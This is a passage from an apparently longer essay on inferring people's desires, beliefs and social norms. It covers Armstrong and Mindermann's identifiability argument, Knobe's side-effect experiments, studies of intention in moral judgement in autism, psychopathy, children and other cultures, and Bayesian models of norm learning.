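This point about reversed signs is the stronger half of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann prove it for any reasonable programming language, although they have no exact definition of "reasonable". The other half, that a realistic description must be more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture, and Daniel Kokotajlo challenged it in a 2019 reply on the forum LessWrong. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may work by representing what people want and how they pursue it. If so, a realistic description would be about as short as the policy. Kokotajlo also compared the problem to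 physics, where a similar argument would suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. His objections seem a good reason to doubt that simplicity favours the description of Grace as a creature of habit. They give less reason to reject the reversed description, which differs from the realistic one by little more than two minus signs.

### What the observer has to add

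Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. A program could start by assuming that people are roughly rational and then adjust its planner to fit their systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising.

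Looking inside the agent may not avoid the problem. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with him, takes his confidence to mean that he has the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Alice is rational in both cases, but her desires and her beliefs about Bob's hand are opposite.

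If Alice were a program, reading her code would show whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. But this only works if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain have no names. Another way to find out is to watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that people who interpret each other this way are already using normative assumptions.

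They also present their result as a case of Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought". This is somewhat misleading, because the "ought" in their comparison is the person's reward function, and what Alice wants is a fact about Alice even if her behaviour does not reveal it. The assumptions they call normative are mostly about rationality. An observer could make all the right assumptions about the murderous Grace and correctly conclude that she wants her friend dead.

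These assumptions can still influence a moral verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann consider manipulative advertising. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing such an advert. Perhaps the advert changed what she wanted and she then acted rationally, or her desires stayed the same and the advert overrode her judgement. Both descriptions fit everything she does, but she has a much stronger complaint against the advertiser if the advert overrode her judgement. An observer who assumes that buyers are always rational will never conclude that an advert manipulated anyone.

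### Moral judgement and the chairman

An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests that moral norms affect the attribution of mental states more directly. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

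Of those who read that the chairman harmed the environment, 82% said he did so intentionally. Of those who read that he helped it, only 23% said he did so intentionally, although in both stories he knew what would happen and did not care. Knobe found a similar difference, 77% against 30%, with a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill, which moves them into or out of the enemy's line of fire. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's ratings averaged 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad but only 1.4 for praise when it was good.

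*Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (Knobe, 2010) reports similar differences for words other than "intentionally", which suggests that the effect isn't a quirk of that word. People are more willing to say that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment than that he "decided" to help it, and their use of "desire" and "in favour of" also varies with whether the outcome is good or bad. Judgments about causes show the effect too. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. Later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Most people say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

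Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of the basic ability people use to understand one another. He rejects the suggestion that people decide to blame the chairman and then look for a justification, partly because patients whose brain damage dulls their emotional reactions give the same answers. He also reports that people who disagree about the morality of harming the environment tend to disagree about whether the chairman harmed it intentionally. If Knobe is right, an accurate model of how people read minds would have to include the observer's moral views.

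### Norm violations as evidence

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, offer an explanation that assumes people only want to predict and explain what others do. When a speaker at a graduation ceremony wears a black gown, nobody concludes that she loves gowns, because speakers are expected to wear one. If she wore it in a café, we would suspect an unusual desire, or perhaps a false belief that it was graduation day. An observer learns little about a person from seeing her follow a norm, but breaking one suggests that she had a reason strong enough to outweigh it.

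We can express this in Bayesian terms, again with invented numbers. Suppose half of all chairmen care about the environment, and 95% of both those who care and those who don't would approve a profitable programme that helps it. Seeing a chairman approve that programme leaves the probability that he doesn't care at 50%. Now suppose the programme harms the environment instead, and 20% of those who care would approve it, compared with 95% of those who don't. Seeing him approve it raises the probability that he doesn't care to 83%. The observer needs to know that chairmen usually have a reason to avoid environmental harm, but does not have to judge whether they are right to avoid it.

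One difficulty with this is that the chairman says in both stories that he doesn't care. Uttich and Lombrozo answer that only the harmful decision shows that he ranks profit above the environment, and that people may call the harm intentional because they treat this ranking as enough like a desire. That is possible, although putting profit first is different from wanting the harm.

They also tested whether breaking a norm matters when the outcome stays the same. In one story, the chairman accepts a 25% risk of environmental harm, and the harm occurs. The industry standard permits a 45% risk in one version and only a 5% risk in the other. On a seven-point scale, people rated it more appropriate to call the harm intentional when he had broken the standard than when he had kept within it (4.96 versus 4.42, in a sample of 431). Across several stories, the effect also appeared when the norm was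 only a convention, such as one about the colour of a product called a Gizmo.

In another experiment, participants played the assistant to a superhero or a supervillain and assessed an employee called Bob. In one story, the villain's Bob robs a bank using a gas whose traces will make the townspeople either more or less ill, and he doesn't care which. When Bob worked for a superhero, people rated harm as more intentional than help, as in Knobe's experiments. When he worked for a villain who expected maximum evil, the difference disappeared, and help scored slightly higher. The participants themselves still thought the harm was bad. This suggests that judgments of intentionality depend on whether Bob breaks the norms of his own group. However, participants had been told to answer as the villain's assistant, so they may have been reporting what such a person would say.

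Other evidence fits both explanations. Uttich and Lombrozo, in *Moral norms inform mental state ascriptions*, found that people rated the harm as more intentional when the chairman accepted a 95% risk of it than when he accepted a 5% risk. Accepting the higher risk reveals more about him, but Knobe could point out that it is also morally worse.

The norm experiments are better evidence, but their effects are small. Changing the industry standard moved the ratings by about half a point, whereas ratings for the original harm and help stories differ by almost four points on the same scale (5.3 and 1.4). Uttich and Lombrozo reply that participants probably applied the general norm against environmental harm whatever the industry standard was. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show how much of the original gap their explanation accounts for. Papadopoulos (2024) also tested their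 account by giving agents psychiatric diagnoses, which were meant to change the norms participants applied to them, but the intentionality ratings did not change.

The two accounts may be closer than they appear. *Putting normativity in its proper place* (2010), a commentary on Knobe's later paper, argues that he conflates what a mental ability is for with how it works. An ability could use moral norms at every step and still be for predicting behaviour.

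If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, a model of minds must represent which norms apply to the agent and how much reason people usually have to follow them. If Knobe is right, a model that imitates human observers must also represent their moral judgments. In both cases, this information is an input to the model's inferences about the chairman rather than a conclusion drawn from them. Knobe noted in 2003 that philosophers might decide that side effects are never intentional, whatever people ordinarily say.

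### Whether norms come before mind reading

In the gown example, nobody has to think about the speaker's mind until she wears the gown in the wrong place. Andrews (2009), in *Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind*, proposes that theory of mind developed from situations like this. She argues that people usually predict behaviour without attributing beliefs, by expecting someone to do what they would do themselves, what people in that role do, or what that person has done before. These methods fail when a normally calm colleague is yelling obscenities at a girl in the street. Before deciding whether to approach him, one has to work out why he is yelling, and Andrews thinks this requires explaining his behaviour by his beliefs and desires.

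From this, Andrews argues that some understanding of norms comes before theory of mind, which develops together with the ability to explain behaviour by reasons. To look for such an explanation, people must first notice that someone has acted unexpectedly in a way that calls for one. Andrews holds that noticing this requires at least an implicit sense of what is appropriate, which is already a grasp of norms.

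She also suggests why explaining people's actions by their reasons would have been useful. If a man called Heinz steals medicine for his sick wife, his community can only punish him or dismiss him as mad unless it understands his reasons. If it does, it may excuse him, refine its rule against theft or start helping people who can't afford medicine.

The weakest step in Andrews's argument is from what people expect to what they find appropriate. Andrews accepts that not every surprise involves a norm. The first left-handed person someone meets is unusual, but nobody demands her reasons. Andrews says that only departures that matter to the community call for reasons. But something can matter to an individual who has no sense that it is wrong. A chimpanzee might attack another that has taken too much meat simply because the attacker wanted the meat.

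This is a problem for Andrews's evidence from animals. She describes chimpanzees that hunt together and give the largest share to whoever did most to catch the prey, and capuchin monkeys that take turns putting their fingers in each other's nostrils, apparently to test their bonds. She takes these as norms in species that lack theory of mind, but both parts of that claim can be disputed. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported that apes looked in anticipation towards the place where a person with a false belief would search. Sceptics can reply that the apes used a rule such as "people look for things where they left them", which is how Andrews explains similar results with infants. But a simple rule could also explain much of the animals' apparent understanding of norms.

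Andrews calls the argument suggestive and leaves open whether the norms are moral, though she notes that some philosophers would count norms of fairness and harm as moral. Another of her examples is the territorial behaviour of chimpanzees in Uganda, which patrol their borders in silence and sometimes kill and eat infants from the neighbouring group. If this behaviour follows a norm, an animal can grasp norms without moral insight.

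In later work, Andrews relies less on explanation by reasons. *Naïve normativity* describes how someone can anticipate flexible behaviour by matching the situation to the group's norms and expecting people to do what they should in their roles. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* adds that we can often explain and understand people, as well as predict them, without considering what they think. Clément and colleagues made a similar point about drivers who stop at red lights. A model based on this approach would start with a community's rules and infer beliefs and desires only when the rules did not explain someone's behaviour.

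### Rationality as a social norm

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and treat rationality itself as a social norm. They model a person as something like a language model trained on the culture around her. She continues a pattern rather than maximising a reward. In effect, she asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. On this account, Grace sweetens her friend's coffee because that is what friends do in an office kitchen.

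On this theory, people learn to list their options and choose the one with the highest expected value, and they do this where their community expects it. Economists may reject a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may face criticism. Elsewhere, people do well without this procedure. Leibo and colleagues cite research on the Hadza of Tanzania, whose expert bow makers produce effective bows without understanding some of the design trade-offs. Many justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way.

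If standards of reasoning vary this much, charity is harder to apply, because the interpreter has to know whose standards the speaker follows. Leibo and colleagues also object that methods which infer preferences from behaviour assume fixed preferences, and so cannot explain someone whose taste changes from rock to electronic music. This objection is fair against the simplest methods, but one of the inverse-planning models that Baker and colleagues tested in 2009 already allowed goals to change.

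A person who just continues patterns looks much like the Grace who follows fixed habits and ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that description degenerate, and they see its high score for simplicity as a failure of Occam's razor. Leibo and colleagues cite Occam's razor in support of their theory, because it needs one mechanism and no built-in reward. Whether this simplicity is an advantage depends on whether people have desires underneath their habits that an observer could get wrong. In any case, the one mechanism is a network trained on the products of an entire culture, so it is far from obvious that the theory assumes less.

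The theory also makes it hard to criticise a community's standards. Leibo and colleagues count a thought as rational if it is a likely continuation given the standards in force, which implies that a fallacy everyone accepts is rational. They call this account of rationality descriptive, and they allow that a community may keep standards of reasoning because these lead to successful predictions. But if some standards lead to better predictions than others, they are in one sense better whether or not anybody enforces them.

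They also define a norm descriptively, as a community's conventional pattern of encouraging or discouraging an act. Like an injunctive norm, this pattern is a fact about the community.

### From these norms to a moral verdict

Suppose a model incorporated all of these arguments and then observed the murderous Grace. The principle of charity and Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions would supply standards of rational belief and choice. With these, the model could conclude that she wants her friend dead and that she should stir in the powder to achieve this. The accounts from Andrews and from Leibo and colleagues would add the norms of the office, so the model could predict that her colleagues will be horrified and demand an explanation. Uttich and Lombrozo's account would let it treat her violation of those norms as further evidence of her motive.

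To judge that she acts wrongly, the model would also need a moral standard, or a bridge principle such as "whatever the community condemns is wrong".

Only Knobe's account makes moral judgement part of attributing mental states, and that judgement is the observer's. A system that learned to attribute mental states by imitating people might therefore pick up their moral views without anyone intending it. It could then report that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and a reader could not tell from the report how much this reflected his state of mind rather than disapproval of what he did.

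## How mind reading and moral judgement are related in people

People who read about the chairman quickly judge what he intended and how much he is to blame, but we can't tell from their answers whether they used one ability for both judgements or two separate ones. The difference matters for building models of minds, because if people can have either ability without the other, improving a model's mind reading will not automatically give it moral judgement. Psychologists have studied the question using stories in which an agent's beliefs and the result of her action support different verdicts, and by testing groups of people who find one of the two tasks unusually hard.

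### When belief and outcome disagree

Grace's story comes from 2007 experiments by Young and colleagues. Grace is pouring coffee for a co-worker at a chemical factory and believes a label that is wrong. In the attempted-harm version, the sugar is labelled "toxic", and she puts none in her own cup. In the accidental-harm version, the poison is labelled "sugar".

Participants almost always judge a failed attempt to kill someone as worse than an accidental killing, according to Young and Waytz's (2013) review, *Mind attribution is for morality*. Tsoi and Young add that people often judge a failed attempt to be just as wrong as a successful one.

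How much weight people give to an agent's beliefs also depends on the kind of judgement they are making. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) compared the effects of belief, desire, causation and consequences on several kinds of judgement. Judgements of wrongness depended mainly on the agent's mental states, whereas blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. So a person can consistently say that Grace's failed attempt was as wrong as a murder but that she deserves a shorter sentence. For every kind of judgement, the agent's belief that she would cause harm mattered most, followed by her desire to cause it.

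An agent's desires can affect how people judge an act even when they make no difference to what the agent does. In an experiment from 2006 that Young and Waytz describe, hijackers order a man called Bill to shoot his friend Frank, who has been having an affair with Bill's wife. If Bill refuses, they will shoot both men and the other passengers. Bill shoots Frank in both of the versions described, but in one he wants Frank dead, and in another he has forgiven Frank and is horrified. Participants held Bill more responsible, and judged the killing more wrong, when he had wanted to do it.

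Participants mostly excuse Grace for poisoning her co-worker by mistake, but they still blame her more than if the powder had been sugar, although her intention was the same. Young (2011) separates the effect of the death from that of the false belief by adding an "extra-lucky" Grace, who also mistakes poison for sugar but does no harm. The Grace who really had sugar does no harm either, so the outcome can't explain any difference in blame between them. The false belief accounts for more of the extra blame than the death does, because people think that an agent whose belief turned out to be false had less reason to hold it.

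Whether Grace had good grounds for her belief is relevant to whether she was careless. But the label read "sugar" in all these cases, so her grounds were equally good whether the powder was sugar or poison. The participants seem to be making a mistake by the norms for belief.

In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people inferred more negligence when the harm was severe. Participants also recommended harsher punishment for severe harm, and this effect remained when the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. So outcomes influence verdicts both directly and through what people conclude about the agent's mind.

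### Interfering with the brain

The 2007 study also measured brain activity, focusing on the right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that responds when people think about what others believe. The area was active for all four versions of the story, and most active for attempted harm, where the verdict depends entirely on what the agent believed. This correlation does not show that people need the area to make moral judgements.

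To test that, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the right temporoparietal junction. According to MIT News, participants in the first experiment received 25 minutes of stimulation before reading the stories, and those in the second received half-second bursts at the moment of judgement. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Participants rated actions like his from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible).

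In both experiments, stimulating the area made people rely less on the agent's mental states than stimulating a control site did. The effect was clearest for attempted harms, which people rated as more permissible. This is good evidence that the area contributes to moral judgement, but the contribution may be modest. Rebecca Saxe, who worked on the study, told MIT News that the stimulation biased people's judgements without reversing them.

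The experiments were also small, with eight participants in the first and twelve in the second, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. Young told Live Science that participants had also judged accidents more harshly, as one would expect if they were losing track of innocent beliefs as well as guilty ones. However, later experiments that stimulated the same area have produced conflicting results about whether judgements of attempts or of accidents change, as *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* describes. The general claim that the area matters is therefore better supported than any account of exactly what it does.

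Damage to another area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, has a more dramatic effect. This region behind the forehead is involved in emotional responses. Young and Waytz describe patients with injuries there who judged attempted harms more permissible than accidents, the reverse of the usual ranking. They suggest that the patients register the harmful intention but have no emotional reaction to it, and so conclude that no harm was done. On this interpretation, someone could know that Grace was trying to kill her co-worker and still not see much wrong with it.

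### Autism

Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking, so researchers have asked whether they also judge actions differently. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) gave autistic adults who could pass standard false-belief tests stories about what a person believed and what happened when they acted. In one story, Janet has read that the local jellyfish are harmless and tells her friend to go swimming. The friend is stung and dies. The autistic adults blamed people like Janet more than the comparison group did, giving less weight to the innocent intention and more to the bad outcome.

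Moran and colleagues treat this as a subtle impairment of theory of mind that the standard tests miss. The autistic adults may instead have understood what Janet believed but still thought she should have been more careful before sending anyone into water full of jellyfish. Kupfer and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but note that there is little evidence on how autistic people judge negligence. They also cite an experiment in which autistic participants made much the same judgements as others when the agent's mental state was very prominent. This suggests the participants could use information about intentions but did not always notice it or give it priority.

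Other moral judgements seem to require much less mind reading. *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* (Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia, 2006) studied autistic children with severe difficulties in theory of mind. Researchers often ask children to compare moral violations, such as pulling someone's hair, with conventional ones, such as drinking soup from the bowl at an elegant dinner. Typically developing children treat the moral violations as more serious and as wrong even if an authority permits them. Autistic children also distinguish the two kinds of violation, and how well they do so does not depend on their scores on simple theory-of-mind tests.

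To test whether the autistic children were just reacting to the victim's tears, Leslie and colleagues added stories about a "cry baby", who is upset for no good reason, for example because another child eats his own cookie. Neither the autistic children nor typically developing preschoolers condemned the child who had caused the crying, so both groups evidently considered whether the victim had a legitimate complaint.

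These results are compatible with those from Moran and colleagues because the tasks differ. To see that pulling hair is wrong, a child needs to know that it hurts and that one shouldn't hurt people for no reason. To excuse Janet, an observer also has to keep her false belief in mind and give it more weight than a death. Autistic children are often less able than other children to explain their judgements of moral violations, so they may reach those judgements differently. Still, a child who does badly on tests of theory of mind can make some basic moral distinctions.

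### Psychopathy

Psychopathy seemed to offer the opposite case: people who understand minds well but lack moral understanding. In 1996, the psychologist James Blair and colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders did as well as other offenders on an advanced theory-of-mind test, which asks why characters in short stories say things they do not literally mean. A year earlier, Blair had given the test of moral and conventional violations to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders. The psychopathic offenders did not make the usual distinction. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they said that even conventional violations would be wrong if the rules allowed them.

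Blair suspected that the psychopaths were trying to make a good impression, which is plausible for people in custody. If so, the test may have measured how they wanted to appear rather than what they understood. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 offenders a version that told them in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so anyone who put every act in that category would get many wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, although some components of the score did. This is a serious problem for the claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral from conventional wrongs, because they may know the difference and not care about it.

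Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found a narrower difference when they gave stories like Grace's to 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic offenders. The two groups differed only on accidents, which the psychopathic offenders judged more permissible than the others did. Young and colleagues suggest that the psychopathic offenders failed to appreciate what the victim went through, and describe these offenders' moral judgement as abnormal.

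The psychopathic offenders' judgement was unusual, but whether it was worse depends on the standard. An observer who judged Grace purely by her belief would call the accidental poisoning permissible, so on this question the psychopathic offenders came closer to that standard than the comparison group did. Most people would not take this as a sign of moral insight, partly because a decent person who had poisoned a colleague by mistake would feel terrible, and we expect onlookers to feel some of that too. But we cannot conclude from the ratings alone that the psychopathic offenders made an error.

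Autistic adults and psychopathic offenders thus depart from the usual judgement of accidents in opposite directions. This suggests that working out what someone believes is a different task from deciding how much the belief should excuse them. It does not show that autistic people can make moral judgements but cannot read minds, since some autistic adults pass false-belief tests. Nor does it show that psychopaths can read minds but cannot make moral judgements, since their moral deficit has become doubtful.

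### How children come to forgive accidents

Children also seem to learn these tasks at different ages. In 2011, Melanie Killen and colleagues told 162 children, aged about 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, a story about a child who leaves a cupcake in a paper bag. A classmate who is tidying up thinks the bag is rubbish and throws it away. Children who failed a false-belief test were more likely to say the classmate had meant to do something bad. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the test also found it more acceptable to punish the classmate.

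In these cases, misreading a mind led to an unfair verdict. But children who pass the test can still judge unfairly. Most pass at four or five, but Young and Waytz say children don't fully forgive accidents until about seven. In between, a child may know that Grace thought the powder was sugar and still think she is as bad as a murderer.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) asked whether this change comes from a new understanding of morality or simply from better theory of mind and self-control. They found that intentions first influence what children call naughty and only later influence whom they would punish. Better mind reading alone would not explain this delay, because a child who uses an intention to judge naughtiness already has the information needed to decide on punishment. Cushman had found a similar difference between judgements of wrongness and punishment in adults.

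Young children may also have a reason to focus on outcomes. According to Kupfer and colleagues, they judge accidents more harshly when the agent took no care than when she did, so they may think that people have a duty to avoid causing harm. Children who seem to judge almost entirely by outcome when asked whether an act was all right can give much more weight to intention when the question is rephrased. Estimates of the age at which children start to forgive accidents are therefore rough.

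Rules can help children predict behaviour before they understand false beliefs. In experiments by Clément and colleagues, three-year-olds predicted a character's behaviour much better when the Maxi story included a rule about where things belong than in the ordinary version. In the second experiment, three-year-olds worked out a rule from a social situation and used it to predict behaviour. This does not show that they could judge someone who broke the rule by mistake.

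### Why the weight of intention varies

Even people who have no difficulty with either task don't always give intentions the same weight. Kupfer and colleagues report that adults judge accidents more harshly when they have to do something else at the same time, although they can still say whether the harm was accidental. So they still know what the agent intended but use that knowledge less in their judgements. After about the age of 60, people are also more likely to judge accidents harshly and to see the agent as negligent.

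How much ignorance reduces blame also depends on the kind of wrong. In experiments that Tsoi and Young describe, people blamed someone much less for putting peanuts in a cousin's food if she did not know about his allergy. Ignorance made less difference when someone slept with a long-lost sibling. Participants even thought it was worse to almost sleep with an actual sibling, but be interrupted by a fire alarm, than to sleep with someone wrongly believed to be one. Tsoi and Young suggest that rules against harm regulate how people treat each other, which makes intentions important, while purity rules protect people from contamination, which is just as dangerous when accidental.

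Loyalty also affects how much an excuse reduces blame. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study of strong political partisans in the United States. Learning that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason reduced the partisans' blame less if the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Praise works differently, since people often praise a helpful result even when the agent could not control it.

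The best-known evidence from other cultures comes from a 2016 study by the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues, which collected moral judgements from 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and two were Western communities, one urban and one rural. Participants judged acts such as theft, physical violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo, committed either on purpose or by accident. Intentions affected judgements in every society, but much more in the two Western communities than in some of the others. Their effect was especially small on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia judged poisoning the water supply about equally harshly whether or not it was deliberate.

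People on Yasawa live in a community that discourages speculation about what others are thinking, a norm that anthropologists call "opacity of mind". Rita McNamara and colleagues tested the norm's influence in a 2019 study. Yasawans at first judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, unlike North Americans. But when the researchers had them think about thoughts before judging, they judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. A short exercise is unlikely to have taught them a new ability. They could probably consider intentions all along but usually had a social reason not to.

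Kupfer and colleagues try to explain all this variation by proposing that people look for information about intentions, and give it more weight, when the benefits outweigh the effort and risks. Finding out what someone intended takes work and may lead to a mistake or a quarrel, but it helps people predict who will be dangerous and decide whom to keep as a friend. A family has good reason to find out whether a cousin meant to cause harm, because its members will have to go on living with him. It may be easier and safer to assume the worst about a stranger from a hostile group.

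The theory brings together a wide range of findings and explains why people may ignore an intention they can infer. But it is so flexible that almost any pattern of judgements could look sensible after the fact, depending on which drawbacks and benefits are counted. The theory would be more convincing if researchers measured these beforehand and used them to predict people's judgements.

Because people's verdicts vary, an accurate model of Grace's mind does not determine how much weight her beliefs should have in a moral judgement. Two systems could both infer that she almost certainly thought the powder was sugar, yet one could excuse her while the other recommended a punishment. Both could match real human verdicts, perhaps because one was trained on ratings of wrongness from people in Los Angeles and the other on ratings of punishment from people on Yasawa. The designer has to choose the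 weight explicitly or let the training data determine it, in which case it will depend on who answered, what they were asked and perhaps how distracted they were.

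## Inferring what other people believe is right

A survey of moral judgements in Los Angeles or on Yasawa shows what people there believe is right, but a newcomer to Grace's office must learn its rules from what her colleagues do and say. Attributing normative beliefs may be the most modest task for a normative theory of mind, but the observer can easily get it wrong, because people sometimes follow rules they privately reject and even defend them in public.

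### What people expect of one another

Suppose everyone in the office asks before sweetening a colleague's coffee. Grace may ask because she thinks it is right, because everyone else does, or because she thinks the others would disapprove if she didn't. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a belief about what others will do in a situation an "empirical expectation", and a belief about what others think one ought to do a "normative expectation". In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe empirical expectations as first-order beliefs, which are about behaviour, and normative expectations as second-order beliefs, which are about other people's beliefs.

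Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains that, on Bicchieri's account, norms are rules people conditionally prefer to follow. For a social norm, the preference depends on expecting others to follow the rule and believing that they expect the same of you. Everyone in an office might prefer to leave the washing-up to somebody else, yet Grace will gladly do her share if she expects the others to do theirs and thinks they expect it of her. If she stops expecting this, she goes back to leaving her cup in the sink. Someone who would wash up regardless of what the others did or thought is acting on a personal conviction.

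A normative expectation can be false, because it is a belief about what other people believe. Suppose all ten people in the office privately think asking about sugar every time is a nuisance, but each believes the other nine insist on it. They all ask, and when somebody forgets, the others frown to fit in. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a norm they think others accept. All ten have the normative expectation without the normative belief, and that is enough to sustain a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

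In the 1980s, H. Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz reported that students at a small American college overestimated how much their peers drank. People make similar mistakes about attitudes as well as behaviour. One reason is that social pressure leads people to express preferences in public that differ from their private ones, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. When the pressure favours a norm, anyone who takes these statements at face value will overestimate support for it.

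A good model of normative beliefs should therefore be able to tell this office apart from one where all ten people sincerely believe that asking is right.

### Norms as a shared cause of behaviour

In the food-truck experiments, an observer explained a student's walk by that student's own beliefs and desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) adds a cause that several people share. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria might see a diner carry her tray across the room to a return station. The diner may simply like returning trays, or there may be a norm. The visitor might then see a second diner leave his tray on the table and a third scold him for it.

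Bayes' rule can combine these observations, as an example with invented numbers shows. The visitor starts with a 50% probability that the norm exists. A diner returns the tray with probability 0.8 if the norm exists and 0.2 if it doesn't. Seeing the first diner return hers raises the visitor's probability to 80%, and seeing the second leave his lowers it back to 50%. Suppose an onlooker would scold the second diner with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. Seeing the scolding then raises the probability to 91%. Because the norm applies to everyone in the room, evidence about it accumulates across diners, while the visitor has to infer each diner's desires separately.

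Tan and Ong compared three theories of how ordinary people think norms work. In the first, a norm affects both what people want and what they do. In the second, it affects what they do but not what they want. In the third, it affects what they do only by changing what they want. The researchers gave 200 Americans two stories, one about a diner called Bailey who leaves a tray behind and one about a pedestrian called Avery who drops crumpled paper in the street. In each, an onlooker may or may not object.

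Participants judged that people are more likely to want to return a tray if there is a norm, and that a norm makes people more likely to return it even when their desires stay the same. Both answers favour the theory in which norms affect both desires and actions. But when the researchers used each theory to predict how participants would revise their opinions after seeing what Bailey and the onlooker did, the other two theories did slightly better. For littering, the theory in which norms affect both did best. All three theories matched the average answers closely, and versions that left out either norms or desires did worse.

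This is good evidence that people use both norms and desires to explain behaviour, but weaker evidence about how they think the two are connected. It also provides little evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar norm, because many participants were sure the norm existed before anyone in the story had acted.

The model can represent an onlooker who enforces a rule even though he doesn't personally care about trays, but it has only one variable for whether the norm exists and none for who believes in it. If the ten people in Grace's office frown convincingly without believing in the norm, the model will give the same answer as it would if they all sincerely believed in it.

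### Learning a community's rules in a simulation

The cafeteria model handles one rule at a time, and someone has to specify that rule. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that choose among 68 candidate rules while pursuing their own goals. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act step by step in a changing environment, each collecting its own rewards. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to produce a "norm-augmented Markov game", where a norm is a function that takes what an agent has done so far and returns 1 if the agent has violated the rule and 0 otherwise.

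The agents live among apple trees beside a river. They gain rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly where few are left and when the river is dirty. Some agents have the role of cleaner or farmer, and parts of the map belong to particular agents. One candidate rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps of it becoming more than 30% polluted.

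An observer updates the probability of each rule as Bayesian theory of mind does for desires, by asking how likely each action would be for an agent that wants apples and obeys the rule. Suppose an agent walks round a neighbour's territory although there are apples inside. In this invented example, the probability of a detour is 0.88 if trespassing is forbidden and 0.27 if it isn't. An observer who initially gave the rule a 5% chance would raise this to about 15% after one detour, 65% after three and 95% after five. A single trespass would then lower it to about 76%. The detours are informative because the agent passes up apples by making them. If there were no apples inside, the observer would learn almost nothing from them.

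Considering every combination of 68 rules would mean comparing about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, so the program updates each rule separately, as if it were the only one. It also assumes that all the other agents already know the rules for certain.

Prohibitions and obligations affect an agent's plans differently. A prohibition makes certain moves less attractive, because the agent subtracts a penalty for breaking the rule from the reward it expects. The agent can then look for apples as usual and avoid the forbidden ones. Under an obligation to clean the river when it gets too dirty, a cleaner stops maximising its own reward, plans a route to the river, cleans it, and then returns to the apples. If several obligations apply, the agent deals with them in the order they arose. An agent unsure of the rules can either follow those above a certain probability or draw a set at random according to their probabilities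 and follow it for a while.

In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error from rewards and punishments can take millions. It did badly on the rule that the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples, giving it an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence that there was no such rule.

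The newcomer also believed in too many rules. If a rule counts as learned once its probability reaches 95%, the newcomer had learned 83% of the five rules by the end, but only 32% of the rules it had learned were among the five. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones. For instance, if cleaners must act when the river is 30% dirty, they must also act at 40%. Others were mistakes. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden.

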